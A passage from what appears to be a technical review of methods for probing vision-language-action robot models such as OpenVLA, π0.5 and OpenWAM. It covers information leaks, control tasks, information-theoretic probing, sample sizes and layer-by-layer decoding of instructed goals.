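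Jiang and colleagues' scene probe doesn't have this weakness, although it uses the same averaged vectors. Each sentence occurs in six scenes, so a probe using only the text could identify the scene at most one time in six. The scene probe was nearly always right, so information from the image must have reached the words' activations. The target probe offers no comparable evidence that the model has connected the instruction to the scene. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that it can't show whether the model has matched the target to the right object. They conclude only that the target's identity isn't completely lost, and the leak doesn't undermine that conclusion.

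Leaving the target's name out of the average would help only partly, because the activations for later words can still carry it. In a backbone like OpenVLA's, each word can draw only on what comes before it, so the activations for "pick up the" can't contain the name, but those for "and place it in the basket" can. Finding "milk" in the activation for "basket" shows that the model has copied the name there, but not that it has connected the name to a carton in the scene.

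The patch probe of Ji and colleagues avoids the leak by reading the image tokens instead. The words "white shoe" alone don't show which patches contain the white shoe, and the scene alone doesn't determine the labels, because they change with the instruction. Averaged over all 270 sites, this probe scored 51.5% on the original OpenWAM, barely above chance, and 77.5% after fine-tuning on scenes where several instructions were possible. A word probe on the text encoder's output would presumably have scored near 100% both times, since the instruction already names the object.

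### When the clock or the arm gives the answer away

Recording before the arm moves prevents a goal probe from relying on elapsed time or arm position. This isn't an option when testing whether the goal is still decodable halfway through a run. By then, the probe could use the time step, since tasks differ in length and a late step suggests a long task. It could also use the arm's position, since an arm already reaching for the ketchup indicates the target.

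Lu and colleagues paired each OpenVLA activation with the state of the scene at the same time step, using only successful runs. In every run, the gripper starts empty, then holds a bowl and finally leaves it on the plate. Someone who knew only how much of the run had passed could guess many of these labels, and the arm's position would help with the rest. The accuracies above 0.90 may partly reflect elapsed time and arm position, though this is an inference. Training the same probe on only the step number and joint positions would show how much of the accuracy they explain.

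The robot model itself can also use time as a proxy for progress. *Is Your Robot's Memory Just a Clock?* (2026) examines models that store earlier camera frames with time stamps, in tasks where the robot has to repeat a movement a set number of times and then press something. Multiplying the time stamps by 1.5, with the frames unchanged, cut successes from 47 to 18, and in every failure the robot pressed too early. Multiplying them by 0.5 led to extra repetitions. A probe for progress in such a model could score well by decoding elapsed time, and only a manipulation like this one would reveal that.

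As a simpler control, *Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations* (2026) trains the same kind of probe on the raw observations. It trains both probes on 50 runs of a task called Add Condiment and tests them on 100 runs from outside the training distribution. The probe on π0.5's activations reached an R² of 0.807. The probe on raw observations had an R² of −2,627.7 and an average error of 11.97 on a scale from 0 to 1.

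The paper concludes that π0.5's processing makes progress linearly decodable. That may well be right, but the control's error was twelve times the length of the scale, which shows that the control failed on unfamiliar input. An ordinary pretrained image encoder or the step number would have been a fairer baseline.

### Same task, same time step

A study of success signals goes further in controlling for time. Zhang, Nie and colleagues (2026), in *What Frozen VLAs Already Know About Success*, trained linear probes to predict how close a robot was to succeeding. (This is a different team from the Zhang and colleagues who swapped the positions of objects in LIBERO-Object.) They used 1,400 successful and failed runs on LIBERO-Goal. In a successful run of length T, the label at step t is

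v_t = 0.99^(T−1−t),

which rises to 1 at the end. In a failed run it is always 0.

| Input to the probe | R², new runs of known tasks | R², unseen tasks |
|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 0.755 | 0.549 |
| π0.5 | 0.738 | 0.551 |
| DINOv2, an image encoder | 0.690 | 0.510 |
| Random projection | 0.557 | 0.392 |
| Robot's own joint and gripper state | 0.201 | 0.111 |
| Progress, t/T | 0.033 | 0.030 |
| Task identity | −0.001 | −0.002 |

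The robot models easily beat the progress and task identity baselines, but both baselines are weak. A linear function of progress, t/T, can't fit a curve that rises in successful runs and stays at zero in failed ones. Zhang and colleagues report time-to-go as a separate baseline, but they define it as 1 − t/T, which makes it equivalent to progress for a linear probe. DINOv2 is a more informative baseline because it has no access to the instruction and no training in robot control. It comes within about 0.05 of π0.5 on known tasks, so much of the signal is evidently visible in the image.

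To rule out time and task identity, Zhang and colleagues compared moments from different runs of the same task at the same time step. They kept pairs whose labels differed by at least 0.20 and counted the probe as correct if it gave the higher score to the moment with the higher label. Across 4,605 pairs, the main π0.5 probe was right 94.22% of the time. Across ten versions of the probe, the average was 92.16% and the lowest was 89.58%. A probe that used only the time step or task identity would score 50%, because both are the same for the two moments in each pair.

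Randomly swapping the labels within pairs also lowered accuracy to about 50%. Any probe's accuracy would fall this way, even if the probe relied entirely on a shortcut, because the swapped labels are random. The evidence that the probe isn't relying on time or task identity comes from how the pairs were matched.

The pairs aren't matched on arm position, however. At step 100, one robot may be lowering the bottle onto the rack while another is still reaching for it. Either the joint angles or the bottle's position in the image could reveal which robot is closer to finishing. A baseline using the joint and gripper state had an R² of only 0.201 in the main test, but Zhang and colleagues don't report how often it would order the matched pairs correctly. Running that baseline on the same 4,605 pairs, or keeping only pairs with similar arm positions, would show whether arm position could explain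 the probe's result.

Matching on the task also fixes the instruction, so these comparisons can't show whether the success signal depends on the instruction. Zhang and colleagues tested that separately by changing the instruction and keeping the image the same. One probe scored the original instruction higher in 53.7% of pairs, and its average score fell by 0.12 when the instruction changed. With another training seed and with another layer, the average rose slightly instead. If the probe measured success at the requested task, it should have scored the original instruction higher far more often. It seems to measure mostly whether the scene looks like a robot is about to finish something.

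Results on other benchmarks also suggest that the probes rely on features of particular tasks. On RobotWin, probes on π0.5's vision features had an R² of 0.87 for new runs of known tasks but −0.85 for unseen tasks. On CALVIN-D, OpenVLA's best R² scores were 0.30 for new runs of known tasks and 0.04 for unseen tasks.

Zhang and colleagues then used the probe to choose among 16 candidate movements sampled from π0.5. In a plate-pushing task, success rose to 44.3%, compared with 33.7% for choosing a candidate at random and 26.7% for π0.5's usual output. Success also rose in a wine-rack task, but barely in a drawer-opening task. However, the software first tried each candidate in a simulator, gave priority to any that completed the task, and otherwise added the simulator's reward to the probe's score. The gain over random choice therefore includes the simulator's contribution as well as the probe's.

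Testing a goal probe requires the opposite matching, where the instruction changes while the scene, time step and arm position stay fixed. At the start of a run, pairing several instructions with the same opening image is enough. Later in the run, a researcher would have to pause the robot, give the model a different instruction with the same camera image and joint positions, and record the activations without letting the arm move.

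| Possible leak | Control | Result so far |
|---|---|---|
| Target's name in the instruction | Probe with the instruction only, or a word-counting classifier | Instruction alone gives 1.000 in Jin and colleagues' name changes |
| Traces left by masking the name | Check that the masked instructions in a pair are identical | Probe still separates 0.728 of pairs |
| Landmark or other wording | Keep the landmark and change only the relation | Instruction alone separates 0.594 of relation pairs |
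| Scene | Several instructions for the same image | Image alone separates no pairs |
| Scene and wording combined | Swap the objects' positions and keep the words | No test yet on SAT-Bench |
| Elapsed time | Compare moments at the same time step | Success probes average 92.16% in Zhang and colleagues' matched pairs |
| Task identity | Compare within a task, and test on unseen tasks | Same matched pairs; R² falls from 0.738 to 0.551 on unseen tasks for π0.5 |
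| Arm position | Record before the arm moves, or match joint positions | Not matched in Zhang and colleagues' pairs |

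## Could the probe have learned the answer by itself?

A goal probe can mislead even if the dataset blocks every leak through the words, the scene and the timing, because the probe can learn to work out the goal itself. Take the instruction "put the item on the far left in the basket". If the activations preserve the sentence and the positions of the objects, a flexible enough probe can learn to find the leftmost object, even if the robot model never does. A large network trained directly on camera images and sentences, without the robot model, might also name the right object every time, but its success would not be evidence about OpenVLA.

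This worry is more serious for probes with greater capacity, meaning those that can learn a wider range of rules. Researchers who study language models were debating capacity before VLAs existed, and most of the remedies come from them.

### Control tasks

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured how much a probe can memorise by giving it a task with nothing to discover. The real task was to predict each word's part of speech from the activations of ELMo, an early language model. For the control task, they drew a random label for each word in the vocabulary and kept that label wherever the word appeared. A probe can solve this only by recognising the word and memorising its label. They then defined

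selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task.

A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control task, a selectivity of 26.0 points. A probe with a hidden layer of 1,000 units scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of only 4.5 points. The larger probe was marginally more accurate on the real task, but it could have reached most of its score by memorising words. Shrinking its hidden layer to ten units cut the control score to 80.6% and left the real-task score almost unchanged at 97.2%. Dropout, a common way to restrain such probes, didn't help.

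The method doesn't transfer directly to a dataset like that of Jiang and colleagues, where each target has exactly one sentence. If every request for milk gets the label "ketchup" and every request for ketchup gets "butter", the control task is just the real task with the names swapped. Any probe that solves one can solve the other, and selectivity is close to zero whatever the probe's capacity. Random labels become a proper control only when each goal has several wordings:

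| Request | Real label | Control label |
|---|---|---|
| the milk | milk | ketchup |
| something to drink | milk | cream cheese |
| something for my cereal | milk | ketchup |
| the salad dressing | salad dressing | milk |
| something for my lettuce | salad dressing | alphabet soup |

Suppose a researcher writes 20 wordings for each of six objects and tests the probe on the same wordings in new scenes. With invented but plausible numbers, a linear probe on all 4,096 numbers of an OpenVLA activation might score 96% on the real labels and 90% on the control labels, a selectivity of 6 points. The researcher then keeps only the 32 directions along which the activations vary most, and the scores become 94% and 45%, a selectivity of 49 points. The second probe is the one to report, because it is only two points less accurate and memorising wordings can no longer account for most of its score.

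Even a linear probe may therefore memorise its labels in robotics. Hewitt and Liang's probe had to memorise labels for thousands of different words, but 120 wordings are few compared with 4,096 weights per object. Testing the probe on wordings absent from its training data is often a simpler remedy, because memorised labels don't help it there.

Selectivity also has a flaw, because accuracy on the control task depends on the activations and not only on the probe's capacity. Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022) showed this in *Probing via Prompting* by running the control task on GPT-2, a language model, before and after resetting all its weights to random values. After the reset, a linear probe's control accuracy fell from 48.75% to 35.76%, and that of a probe with hidden layers fell from 69.58% to 45.71%.

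This matters most when comparing layers. Hewitt and Liang found that a linear probe was slightly less accurate on ELMo's second layer than on its first (96.6% against 97.2%) but more selective (31.4 points against 26.0). They suggest that words are harder to identify in the second layer, so the probe can't rely on them as much. The same could happen in a robot model. If a later layer makes "something to drink" and "something for my cereal" harder to tell apart, selectivity rises, even though the request for milk may be no clearer.

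### Information and effort

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, reject the idea of penalising capable probes. They define probing as estimating how much information the activation R carries about the label T:

I(T; R) = H(T) − H(T | R),

the same measure that Li, Jangir and colleagues applied to verbs. No probe can get its average loss, measured in bits, below the remaining uncertainty H(T | R), so every probe gives a lower bound on the information. With six equally likely goals, H(T) is 2.58 bits. A probe with a loss of 0.4 bits shows that the activations carry at least 2.18 bits, and a larger probe with a loss of 0.1 shows that they carry at least 2.48. On this view, the larger probe is simply the better measuring instrument.

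Pimentel and colleagues point out an awkward consequence of their argument. Processing can't add information about the label, and it removes none if different inputs always produce different activations, so the activations then carry exactly as much information about the label as the input does. An instruction to a robot fixes the goal, so all 2.58 bits of information about the goal are present before the first layer and remain in any layer that keeps the inputs distinct. By this measure, the goal would survive almost everywhere, and finding that it did would teach us nothing about the model.

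That conclusion applies to all of a layer's activations together. A probe usually receives only some of them, or their average, and the information can actually be missing from that input. OpenWAM's image tokens contain no information about the instruction before the first cross-attention, so no probe could recover it from them at that stage.

Pimentel and colleagues propose comparing the activation with a reduced version of it, c(R), from which they have removed something on purpose:

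gain = I(T; R) − I(T; c(R)).

For language, c removed the context and kept only the word. A version for robots could discard the picture and keep the instruction. The gain would then be zero for "the milk", because the name alone determines the label, and positive for "the item on the far left".

The true gain can't be negative, but an estimate of it can be, because each term comes from an imperfect probe. Pimentel and colleagues estimated how much more information about parts of speech BERT, a language model, provides than ordinary word vectors, and found a positive gain in only five of eleven languages. *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes* (2020) shows that the error in the estimate is the difference between the two probes' shortfalls, so it is small when both probes fit about equally well. A probe on 4,096 numbers and one on a short list of words may not fit equally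 well, so the error may be larger.

Pimentel and colleagues end up recommending that researchers study how easily information can be extracted, and a measure of that already existed. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, imagine a sender who has the activations and the labels, and a receiver who has only the activations. They count the bits needed to transmit the labels. In one version, the sender transmits a first batch of labels without any model. Both sides then train the same probe on that batch and use its predictions to compress the next one, and so on:

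L = t₁ · log₂ K − Σ log₂ p(each later label | its activation),

where t₁ is the size of the first batch, K is the number of possible labels, and each probability p comes from the probe trained on all earlier batches. A probe that learns from few examples gives a short code.

Suppose there are 60 recordings, ten goals and batches of 20. The first batch takes 20 × 3.32 = 66.4 bits to encode. If the probe then gives the right goal a probability of 0.8 in the second batch and 0.9 in the third, those batches take 6.4 and 3.0 bits, for a total of 76. If another layer's probe gives the right goal a probability of only 0.2 in the second batch but also reaches 0.9 in the third, the total is 116 bits. Both probes perform equally well by the last batch, but the goal is much easier to extract from the first layer.

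Voita and Titov also tested a second version, which directly counts the bits needed to transmit the probe's weights, and its results agreed with those of the first. On ELMo's word vectors before context is added, a probe with two hidden layers scored 96.3% on Hewitt and Liang's random labels and 93.7% on the real ones, so its selectivity was negative. Yet the random labels took 302 kilobits to transmit and the real ones 173. Of the ten probe sizes tested on these vectors, eight scored higher on the random labels, but none needed a longer code for the real ones.

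Code length suits goal probes because a researcher can compute it by training an ordinary probe several times. But it doesn't help when the target's name leaks through the instruction, because a name is very easy to extract and so produces a short code.

### Sixty recordings in thousands of dimensions

A linear probe with thousands of weights per object can fit 60 recordings to any labels, even random ones, unless some recordings are exact duplicates or combinations of others. Even perfect accuracy on the training data therefore doesn't show that the recordings contain the answer, so the probe has to be judged only by its accuracy on held-out data.

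Held-out accuracy on so few recordings is uncertain. Suppose a test set holds 12 of Jiang and colleagues' 60 conditions and the probe gets them all right. The lower end of a 95% confidence interval is the true accuracy L at which a perfect score would happen only 2.5% of the time:

L¹² = 0.025, so L = 0.025^(1/12) = 0.735.

A probe that is wrong a quarter of the time on new conditions could thus have produced the perfect score. The same calculation gives these intervals for other results:

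| Correct on held-out items | 95% interval for the true accuracy |
|---|---|
| 10 of 10 | 69.2% to 100% |
| 11 of 12 | 61.5% to 99.8% |
| 12 of 12 | 73.5% to 100% |
| 60 of 60 | 94.0% to 100% |
| 180 of 180 | 98.0% to 100% |

Although cross-validation can use each of the 60 conditions as a test item once, the conditions share ten scenes and ten sentences, so they provide less evidence than 60 unrelated ones would. If the scene were the real unit of evidence, the row for ten would be closer to the truth than the row for 60. Even 69.2% is far above the 10% expected from guessing, so the data still show that the target is decodable, but they don't support a precise accuracy figure.

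Comparisons between layers are even less reliable. *On the data requirements of probing* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2022) compares two probes with McNemar's test, which uses only the items that one probe gets right and the other gets wrong. With an exact version of the test, at least six such items must favour the same probe for the difference to be significant at the usual 5% level, since six out of six gives p = 2 × 0.5⁶ = 0.031 and five out of five gives 0.063. On 12 test items, a layer with a perfect score would differ significantly only from a layer that got at least half of them wrong, so a dip from 100% to 75% in the middle of a network could easily be noise.

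Zhu and colleagues suggest running a small pilot and using the difference it finds to estimate how much data is needed for an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. Ji and colleagues' patch probe is in a better position, with 255 usable scenes. If the scenes are independent, the margin of error on a score of 77.5% at a single site is at most about five points.

### Linear and nonlinear probes

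The main reason to prefer a linear probe is that some computations are beyond it. Suppose the milk and the ketchup stand side by side, and the instruction asks for the item on the left or the item on the right. Let s be 1 for "left" and −1 for "right", and let p be 1 if the milk is on the left and −1 if it is on the right. The milk is the target exactly when

s · p = 1.

No weighted sum of s and p reproduces that product, so a linear probe on them can get at most three of the four cases right. This limit holds however well the sentence and the picture are each encoded, as long as nothing has combined them. If a linear probe on the activations gets all four cases right in new scenes, something before the probe must have combined the two. A probe with a small hidden layer could combine them itself, so its success would be much weaker evidence.

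A linear probe, however, misses information stored in another form. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) seem to have found a case of this in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*. They had GPT-OSS-20B, an open language model, navigate text mazes one step at a time towards a goal square. Their probes received one activation and the coordinates of a cell, and predicted whether that cell held the agent, the goal, a wall, open floor or padding. A probe with a hidden layer of 1,024 units was right for around 70% of cells, and for 75.7% on 11 by 11 grids, where a linear probe was right for 39.1%. The researchers conclude that the model encodes its surroundings nonlinearly.

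The nonlinear probe rarely missed the goal square, but it also marked neighbouring squares as the goal. Even on the largest grids, the square it rated most likely was on average less than two steps from the correct one.

The gap between the two probes may come from the way they received the coordinates. For a cell in column x and row y, the linear probe's score for "goal" has the form

w · h + u·x + v·y + b,

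where h is the activation. The activation shifts the score of every cell in a grid by the same amount, so the cell with the highest score is the same in every maze, normally a corner. The probe would fail even if the activation contained the goal's column g as a plain number, because checking whether x is close to g requires the product of the two. A fairer linear test would predict the goal's coordinates directly, or fit a separate linear probe for each cell. The low score is therefore not good evidence that the encoding is nonlinear.

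It also doesn't follow that the nonlinear probe computed the map by itself. It had about 3 million weights, compared with about 14,000 in the linear probe, so it could compute far more, but it also had to do the multiplication that the format required. Arghal and colleagues checked capacity in a related experiment, where they decoded the agent's next ten moves with networks of one, two and four layers. They reasoned that if the decoder were solving the maze itself, the largest network should do best. The two-layer network did best overall. From activations recorded after the model had reasoned, it predicted the first move correctly 66.5% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. This is some evidence that the decoder wasn't solving the maze itself, although the four-layer network may have done worse because it overfitted, having been trained on only 3,000 runs.

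For robot models, Jeong, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue the opposite case in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis for Vision-Language-Action Models*. They prove that, for a broad class of physical systems, there is a representation from which a weighted sum can predict, to any desired accuracy, a quantity such as an object's height after a given movement. The weights depend on the movement. The theorem does not establish whether training produces such a representation.

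They tested it on OpenVLA-OFT with one LIBERO task, in which the robot puts two mugs on two plates. At each of 404 moments, they tried 32 short movements in the simulator and recorded how the mugs moved. A probe that multiplies features of the activation by features of the movement predicted the mugs' displacement with an R² of 0.90 to 0.98 on new runs. Replacing this probe with neural networks raised R² by at most about 0.03. A probe that only adds the two kinds of feature, as Arghal and colleagues' linear probe does, had an R² of 0.80 to 0.95.

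So the two studies don't contradict each other, because they probed different models for different things, and Jeong and colleagues' probe could multiply, unlike Arghal and colleagues'. Neither study settles whether an instructed goal has a linear form in a VLA. Jeong and colleagues kept the instruction the same, so their probes decode the physics of the mugs and can't show anything about which mug a person asked for.

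A sensible approach is to start with a linear probe, in a format that lets it succeed, and add capacity only if it fails. In their survey *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) advise extra caution when only the nonlinear probe succeeds. They also recommend reporting control tasks and repeating the fit with other random seeds and data splits.

### Untrained models and raw inputs

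Success with a linear probe still doesn't prove that training taught the model anything. A network with random weights also mixes its inputs, and among thousands of random mixtures, a linear probe may find some that act like the product of "left" and the milk's position. To check for this, researchers can randomize the model's weights, record activations for the same images and instructions, and fit the same probe again. Any accuracy that remains comes from the input, the architecture and the probe.

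The result depends heavily on which weights the researcher resets. Hewitt and Liang kept ELMo's trained word vectors and put an untrained network on top. A linear probe for parts of speech scored 96.3%, almost as much as on the trained layers. Li and colleagues reset everything in GPT-2, and their linear probe's score fell from 89.56% to 38.84%. The models and data differ, but the most likely reason for the contrast is that trained word vectors already contain most of the answer. Here too, code length distinguishes trained layers from random ones better than accuracy does. Voita and Titov's probes scored 97.8% on a trained ELMo layer and 95.7% on a random one, both on top of trained word vectors, but the labels took 192 kilobits to transmit with the trained layer and 294 with the random one.

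In a VLA, a researcher could reset the whole model, reset only the layers above the word and image encoders, or use the vision-language model from before robot training. The last comparison is often the most useful because it isolates what robot training added or destroyed.

A raw-input baseline fits the probe directly to the word vectors and image features that the network receives. When instructions name the target, this baseline can reach 100%, and an untrained network may well do the same, so a word probe can hardly show that training helped. Instructions that describe the target leave room for the trained model to do better.

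Ji and colleagues tested OpenWAM before and after fine-tuning with the same probe, scenes and sentences, which is close to an ideal comparison. If the probe could have matched "the white shoe" to the right patches by itself, it should have done so on the original model too, so the improvement must come from the activations.

### When a probe fails

A probe can score low even when the goal is encoded. The information may be in other tokens or in a form that the probe can't express, or there may be too few examples to find it. Barez and colleagues therefore list "not encoded" among the conclusions that low accuracy can't support. Information theory supports the same conclusion, because a probe gives only a lower bound on the information, and a bad probe gives a bound near zero.

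A probe's failure is more informative when the same probe succeeds elsewhere. The 51.5% on the original OpenWAM could have meant that 515 instructions were too few or that the labels were poor, but the 77.5% after fine-tuning makes both explanations unlikely. The original model may instead have encoded different kinds of object in different ways. Fitting a separate probe for each kind would test this.

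If no such success is available, a researcher can create one by adding an artificial marker to the activations of the requested object's patches and refitting the probe. If the probe detects the marker only when it is as large as the activations themselves, its failure on the untouched model is very weak evidence that the model has no marker of its own. If it reliably detects a marker a hundredth of that size, the model probably has no comparable marker, at least in the layer and tokens the probe received.

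## How far through the model can the goal be decoded?

Decoding scores for the goal range from barely above chance to nearly 100%. They come from different models, tokens and labels, so each score should be compared with its own chance level.

| Where the probe reads | Label | Accuracy | Chance | Compared with | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction words, π0.5 and GR00T N1.7 | named target | close to 100% | 10% in simulation, 16.7% in real scenes | same models before fine-tuning | Jiang and colleagues |
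| Image patches, OpenWAM as released | whether a patch belongs to the instructed object | 51.5% | 50% | same model after training to follow instructions | Ji and colleagues |
| Image patches, OpenWAM after that training | same | 77.5% | 50% | released model | Ji and colleagues |
| Backbone of π0.5, layer 13 | which task | 76.4% | 25% for four tasks, 10% for ten | action expert | Grant and colleagues |
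| Action expert of π0.5, layer 17 | which task | 62.6% | same | backbone | Grant and colleagues |

### The words keep the target

Jiang and colleagues fitted a separate word probe at each layer they analysed, and the target stayed almost perfectly decodable in both models. A high score near the input means little because the instruction contains the target's name, but the name also remained decodable in later layers, where it could have faded. The same holds for OpenVLA, where Jin and colleagues' probes scored 1.000 at layers 8 and 16 and at the last layer.

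The models before fine-tuning serve as a control. A model fine-tuned on LIBERO-Object has little need to keep the target's name, because the scene already determines the task. If fine-tuning had erased the name, probe accuracy would have been lower afterwards. Jiang and colleagues report no control with random labels, but it would have been of little use with one sentence per target.

Scores this close to 100% can't show whether the target is easier to read at one layer than at another. The target might dominate the activations at layer 1 and be only faintly present at layer 12, and a probe with thousands of weights could still identify it every time at both layers. To see such differences, Jiang and colleagues looked at how the activations are arranged.

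### Fine-tuning rearranges the words around the scene

They began with UMAP, a method that plots high-dimensional vectors as points on a plane and tries to keep similar vectors near each other. Each of the 60 pairs of scene and target became one point. Before fine-tuning, the points for π0.5 clustered by target at all four layers they show (1, 6, 13 and 18). After fine-tuning, they still clustered by target at layer 1, where the words have had little chance to take up information from the picture. In the middle layers they clustered by scene, so "milk" in scene A lay closer to "ketchup" in scene A than to "milk" in scene B. At layer 18 the points were more scattered, with some grouping by target.

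It is easy to read too much into UMAP plots, so Jiang and colleagues also measured the change. At each layer, they combined the 60 activations from before fine-tuning with the 60 from after it, and used semi-nonnegative matrix factorisation to approximate all 120 as mixtures of the same 12 patterns, or components. Each activation is then described by 12 numbers, all zero or more, which give the amount of each component in it.

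For each component they then tried to predict its amount from the scene label alone, from the target label alone, and from both added together. The share of variance that each prediction explains is R²_S, R²_T and R²_ST. From these they computed

U_scene = R²_ST − R²_T,

U_target = R²_ST − R²_S.

U_scene is the variance that the scene explains over and above the target, and U_target is the reverse.

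If a component appears only when someone asks for milk, the target label predicts it perfectly, so R²_T and R²_ST are both 1 and U_scene is 0. The scene label also predicts it slightly, because milk is a possible target in only six of the ten scenes. Across the 60 conditions, R²_S is 0.074, so U_target is 0.926. Either label could explain the remaining 0.074 of the variance, which the formula assigns to neither.

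All 12 components gained scene variance and lost target variance at every layer analysed from layer 2 onwards. Jiang and colleagues report a similar shift in GR00T N1.7.

This is consistent with near-perfect probe accuracy because a probe can be accurate even when the target accounts for little of the variance. Suppose one direction in the activations carries the scene and has a variance of 99, while another carries the target and has a variance of 1. The target then accounts for 1% of the total, but a probe that uses only the target's direction will be right every time if nothing else varies along it. Fine-tuning could therefore greatly shrink the target's share before probe accuracy fell.

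The formula can miss information about where the requested object is. To pick up the milk, a robot needs to know where the milk is in the current scene, which depends on the combination of scene and target. The prediction from both labels only adds their separate effects, so it can miss such combinations entirely. For example, in a Latin-square set, where every object stands in every place once, a component that tracks how far left the requested object is has the same average for every scene and for every target. R²_S, R²_T and R²_ST are then all zero, and the component appears unrelated to either label even though it locates the requested object perfectly. A fall in U_target therefore doesn't establish that the model has lost the link between the request and the object.

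Grant and colleagues found a different pattern when they compared two versions of OpenVLA fine-tuned on the same LIBERO tasks: the original, which uses discrete action tokens, and OpenVLA-OFT. They gave both the same images and compared the average activation at each layer. The averages were almost identical in layers 1 to 15 (cosine similarity above 0.999) and differed most at the last layer (0.917 to 0.938). The changes therefore seem to occur late in the network, whereas Jiang and colleagues saw them from layer 2. But an average over images hides how activations vary between scenes, and both versions had already learned the LIBERO tasks, so a shift like the one in π0.5 could have happened in both without showing up in this comparison.

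### The image patches

A model that carries the word "milk" to its last layer may never have linked it to the carton. The patch probe tests for that link and found almost no sign of it in the released OpenWAM, where scores averaged 51.5%. That average is not pure noise, because the middle half of scenes scored between 50.3% and 51.9%, which means at least three quarters of scenes were slightly above chance.

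Ji and colleagues then trained the same model on RoboTwin-IF, where the first image is compatible with several instructions. The average rose by 26.0 percentage points (95% interval 25.4 to 26.7) to 77.5%, and 253 of 255 scenes improved. The probe correctly classified 77.9% of the instructed object's patches, up from 52.0%, and 77.0% of the other objects' patches, up from 51.0%. Because both measures rose, a greater tendency to label patches "target" cannot alone explain the gain. The probe also labelled fewer background patches as the target (27.2%, down from 45.6%), although it was not fitted on background patches.

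The sites differed widely after this training. Of the 270 probed, 91 reached at least 90%, which none had done before. The overall mean was 77.5%, so the other 179 must have averaged about 71% or less. Probing only one site could therefore have given a much better or much worse impression of the same model.

Accuracy rose significantly at 257 of the 270 sites and fell significantly at none. Five of the other 13 sites come before cross-attention in the first block, where accuracy has to stay at chance. That leaves at most eight sites that the instruction could have reached but where the probe detected no improvement.

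Ji and colleagues measured how much of the patches' cross-attention goes to words that distinguish one instruction from another in the same scene. That share fell by about a fifth after training, so greater attention to the words does not explain the gain. The attention did become more selective. Before training, the target's patches attended to those words about 1% more than the other object's patches did, and after training about 5% more. This difference is still small, so later computation in each block probably accounts for much of the separation between the objects.

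For a view of how the signal develops with depth, Ji and colleagues turned to another OpenWAM checkpoint, one trained on LIBERO that mostly ignores changed instructions. They took scenes with two candidate objects, A and B, and subtracted B's average activation from A's. Call this difference Δ_A when the instruction names A and Δ_B when it names B. Half the change between them,

I = ½(Δ_A − Δ_B),

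is the part of the difference that reverses with the instruction. Anything that stays the same under both instructions, such as the objects' colours, cancels out.

Counting blocks from 0, the average I had a length below 0.8 in blocks 0 to 4 and began to grow at blocks 5 and 6. It peaked near 7 at block 11, then shrank to between 1.4 and 2.6 in blocks 18 to 27. The instruction's effect on the model's representations of the objects was therefore strongest about a third of the way through. These lengths are not probe accuracies, and a short vector is still easy to decode if little else varies in its direction.

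Ji and colleagues also tested the patch probe on 15 scenes used neither to fit the probe nor to fine-tune the robot. It scored 51.4% on the released model and 65.9% on a version trained to follow instructions more briefly and on less data. The second score is well below 77.5%, but the scenes and the amount of training both changed, so the drop can't be attributed to unfamiliar scenes alone.

### From the backbone to the action expert

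In π0.5, the goal must pass from the backbone to the action expert before it can affect movement. Grant and colleagues trained classifiers on both parts to identify the goal in LIBERO-Goal, where all tasks take place at the same table.

| Layer | Backbone | Action expert |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 56.4% | 64.0% |
| 9 | | 66.4% (highest) |
| 13 | 76.4% (highest) | |
| 17 | 68.9% | 62.6% |

They conclude that the backbone refines the goal, while the expert has some information about the goal throughout but never improves on that information. The shape of the curves supports this, but the size of the gap depends on which layers are compared. The backbone's best layer beats the expert's last layer by 13.8 percentage points. The gap between their best layers is 10.0 points, and the gap at layer 17 is only 6.3. Grant and colleagues had 114 examples in a related analysis of the expert. If this comparison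 used a similar number, 6.3 points is about seven examples, which is too few to support a strong conclusion.

That related analysis gave a higher score for the same layer of the expert. Linear discriminant analysis, which finds the directions that best separate known groups, told four LIBERO-Goal tasks apart with 71.9% accuracy, compared with 25% by chance. It found three such directions, but three is the maximum for four groups, so that count is not evidence of how π0.5 stores goals.

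Grant and colleagues also observe that the numbers in the activation that best separate the goals hardly overlap with those that most affect the movement. They take this as consistent with separate subspaces for the goal and for motor control. It is weak evidence. They picked out 20 of the 1,024 numbers for goals and 15 for movement, and two random selections of that size would share on average

20 × 15 / 1,024 = 0.29

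numbers. Almost no overlap is what chance would produce.

The expert's activations also determine the next movement, so without matched arm positions, 62.6% could partly be the score of an action probe.

SmolVLA shows the reverse pattern when probes predict the true physical state during a run instead of the goal. Grant and colleagues trained such probes, and on a measure they call the oracle ratio, the expert scored 0.58 and the backbone 0.13. The expert's activation has 480 numbers and the backbone's has 960, so size doesn't explain the expert's higher score. Together with the π0.5 result, this suggests that the backbone holds more about the goal and the expert more about the state. But the two results come from different models, so a proper test would use goal and state probes on both parts of one model.

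OpenVLA-OFT has no separate expert. Probes for the task scored between 97.7% and 100% by layer 8 of 32, but unless the tasks share a scene, these probes can identify the task from the image alone. Probes for how long the run would last peaked later, with an R² of 0.845 at layer 0, 0.941 at layer 24 and 0.915 at layer 31. Much of that may also come from recognising the task, since some tasks take longer than others.

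In the same study, a linear probe identified the category of prompt with over 99% accuracy in the late layers of all five language-capable models. The categories include an empty prompt, a negated one and one with a different object. This figure also needs careful interpretation, because telling an empty instruction from a full one requires no information about which object the person wants.

The weights of π0.5's backbone may help explain why goal decoding drops after layer 13. Grant and colleagues matched neurons to groups of words by projecting the neurons' weights onto a vocabulary. Between layer 0 and layer 17, the share of neurons associated with motion verbs rose from 25.8% to 40.3%, and the share associated with the gripper tripled to 18.2%. The share associated with objects fell from 22.3% to 17.7%. The last layers may therefore encode more about how to move and less about what to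 fetch. However, the analysis covers only the weights, so it doesn't show which neurons were active in any given run.

### A probe that drives the robot

*Knowing More, Acting Better* (Zhang, Ouyang and colleagues, 2025) uses the word "probe" in a different sense. Its method, Hierarchical Action Probing, trains a controller on the image tokens from all layers of a frozen language model, such as the 32-layer version of Llama 2. A small network compresses each layer's activations to 512 numbers, and another turns the combined result into an action. Reinforcement learning trains these networks on household rearrangement tasks in a simulator, so the score is the share of tasks completed.

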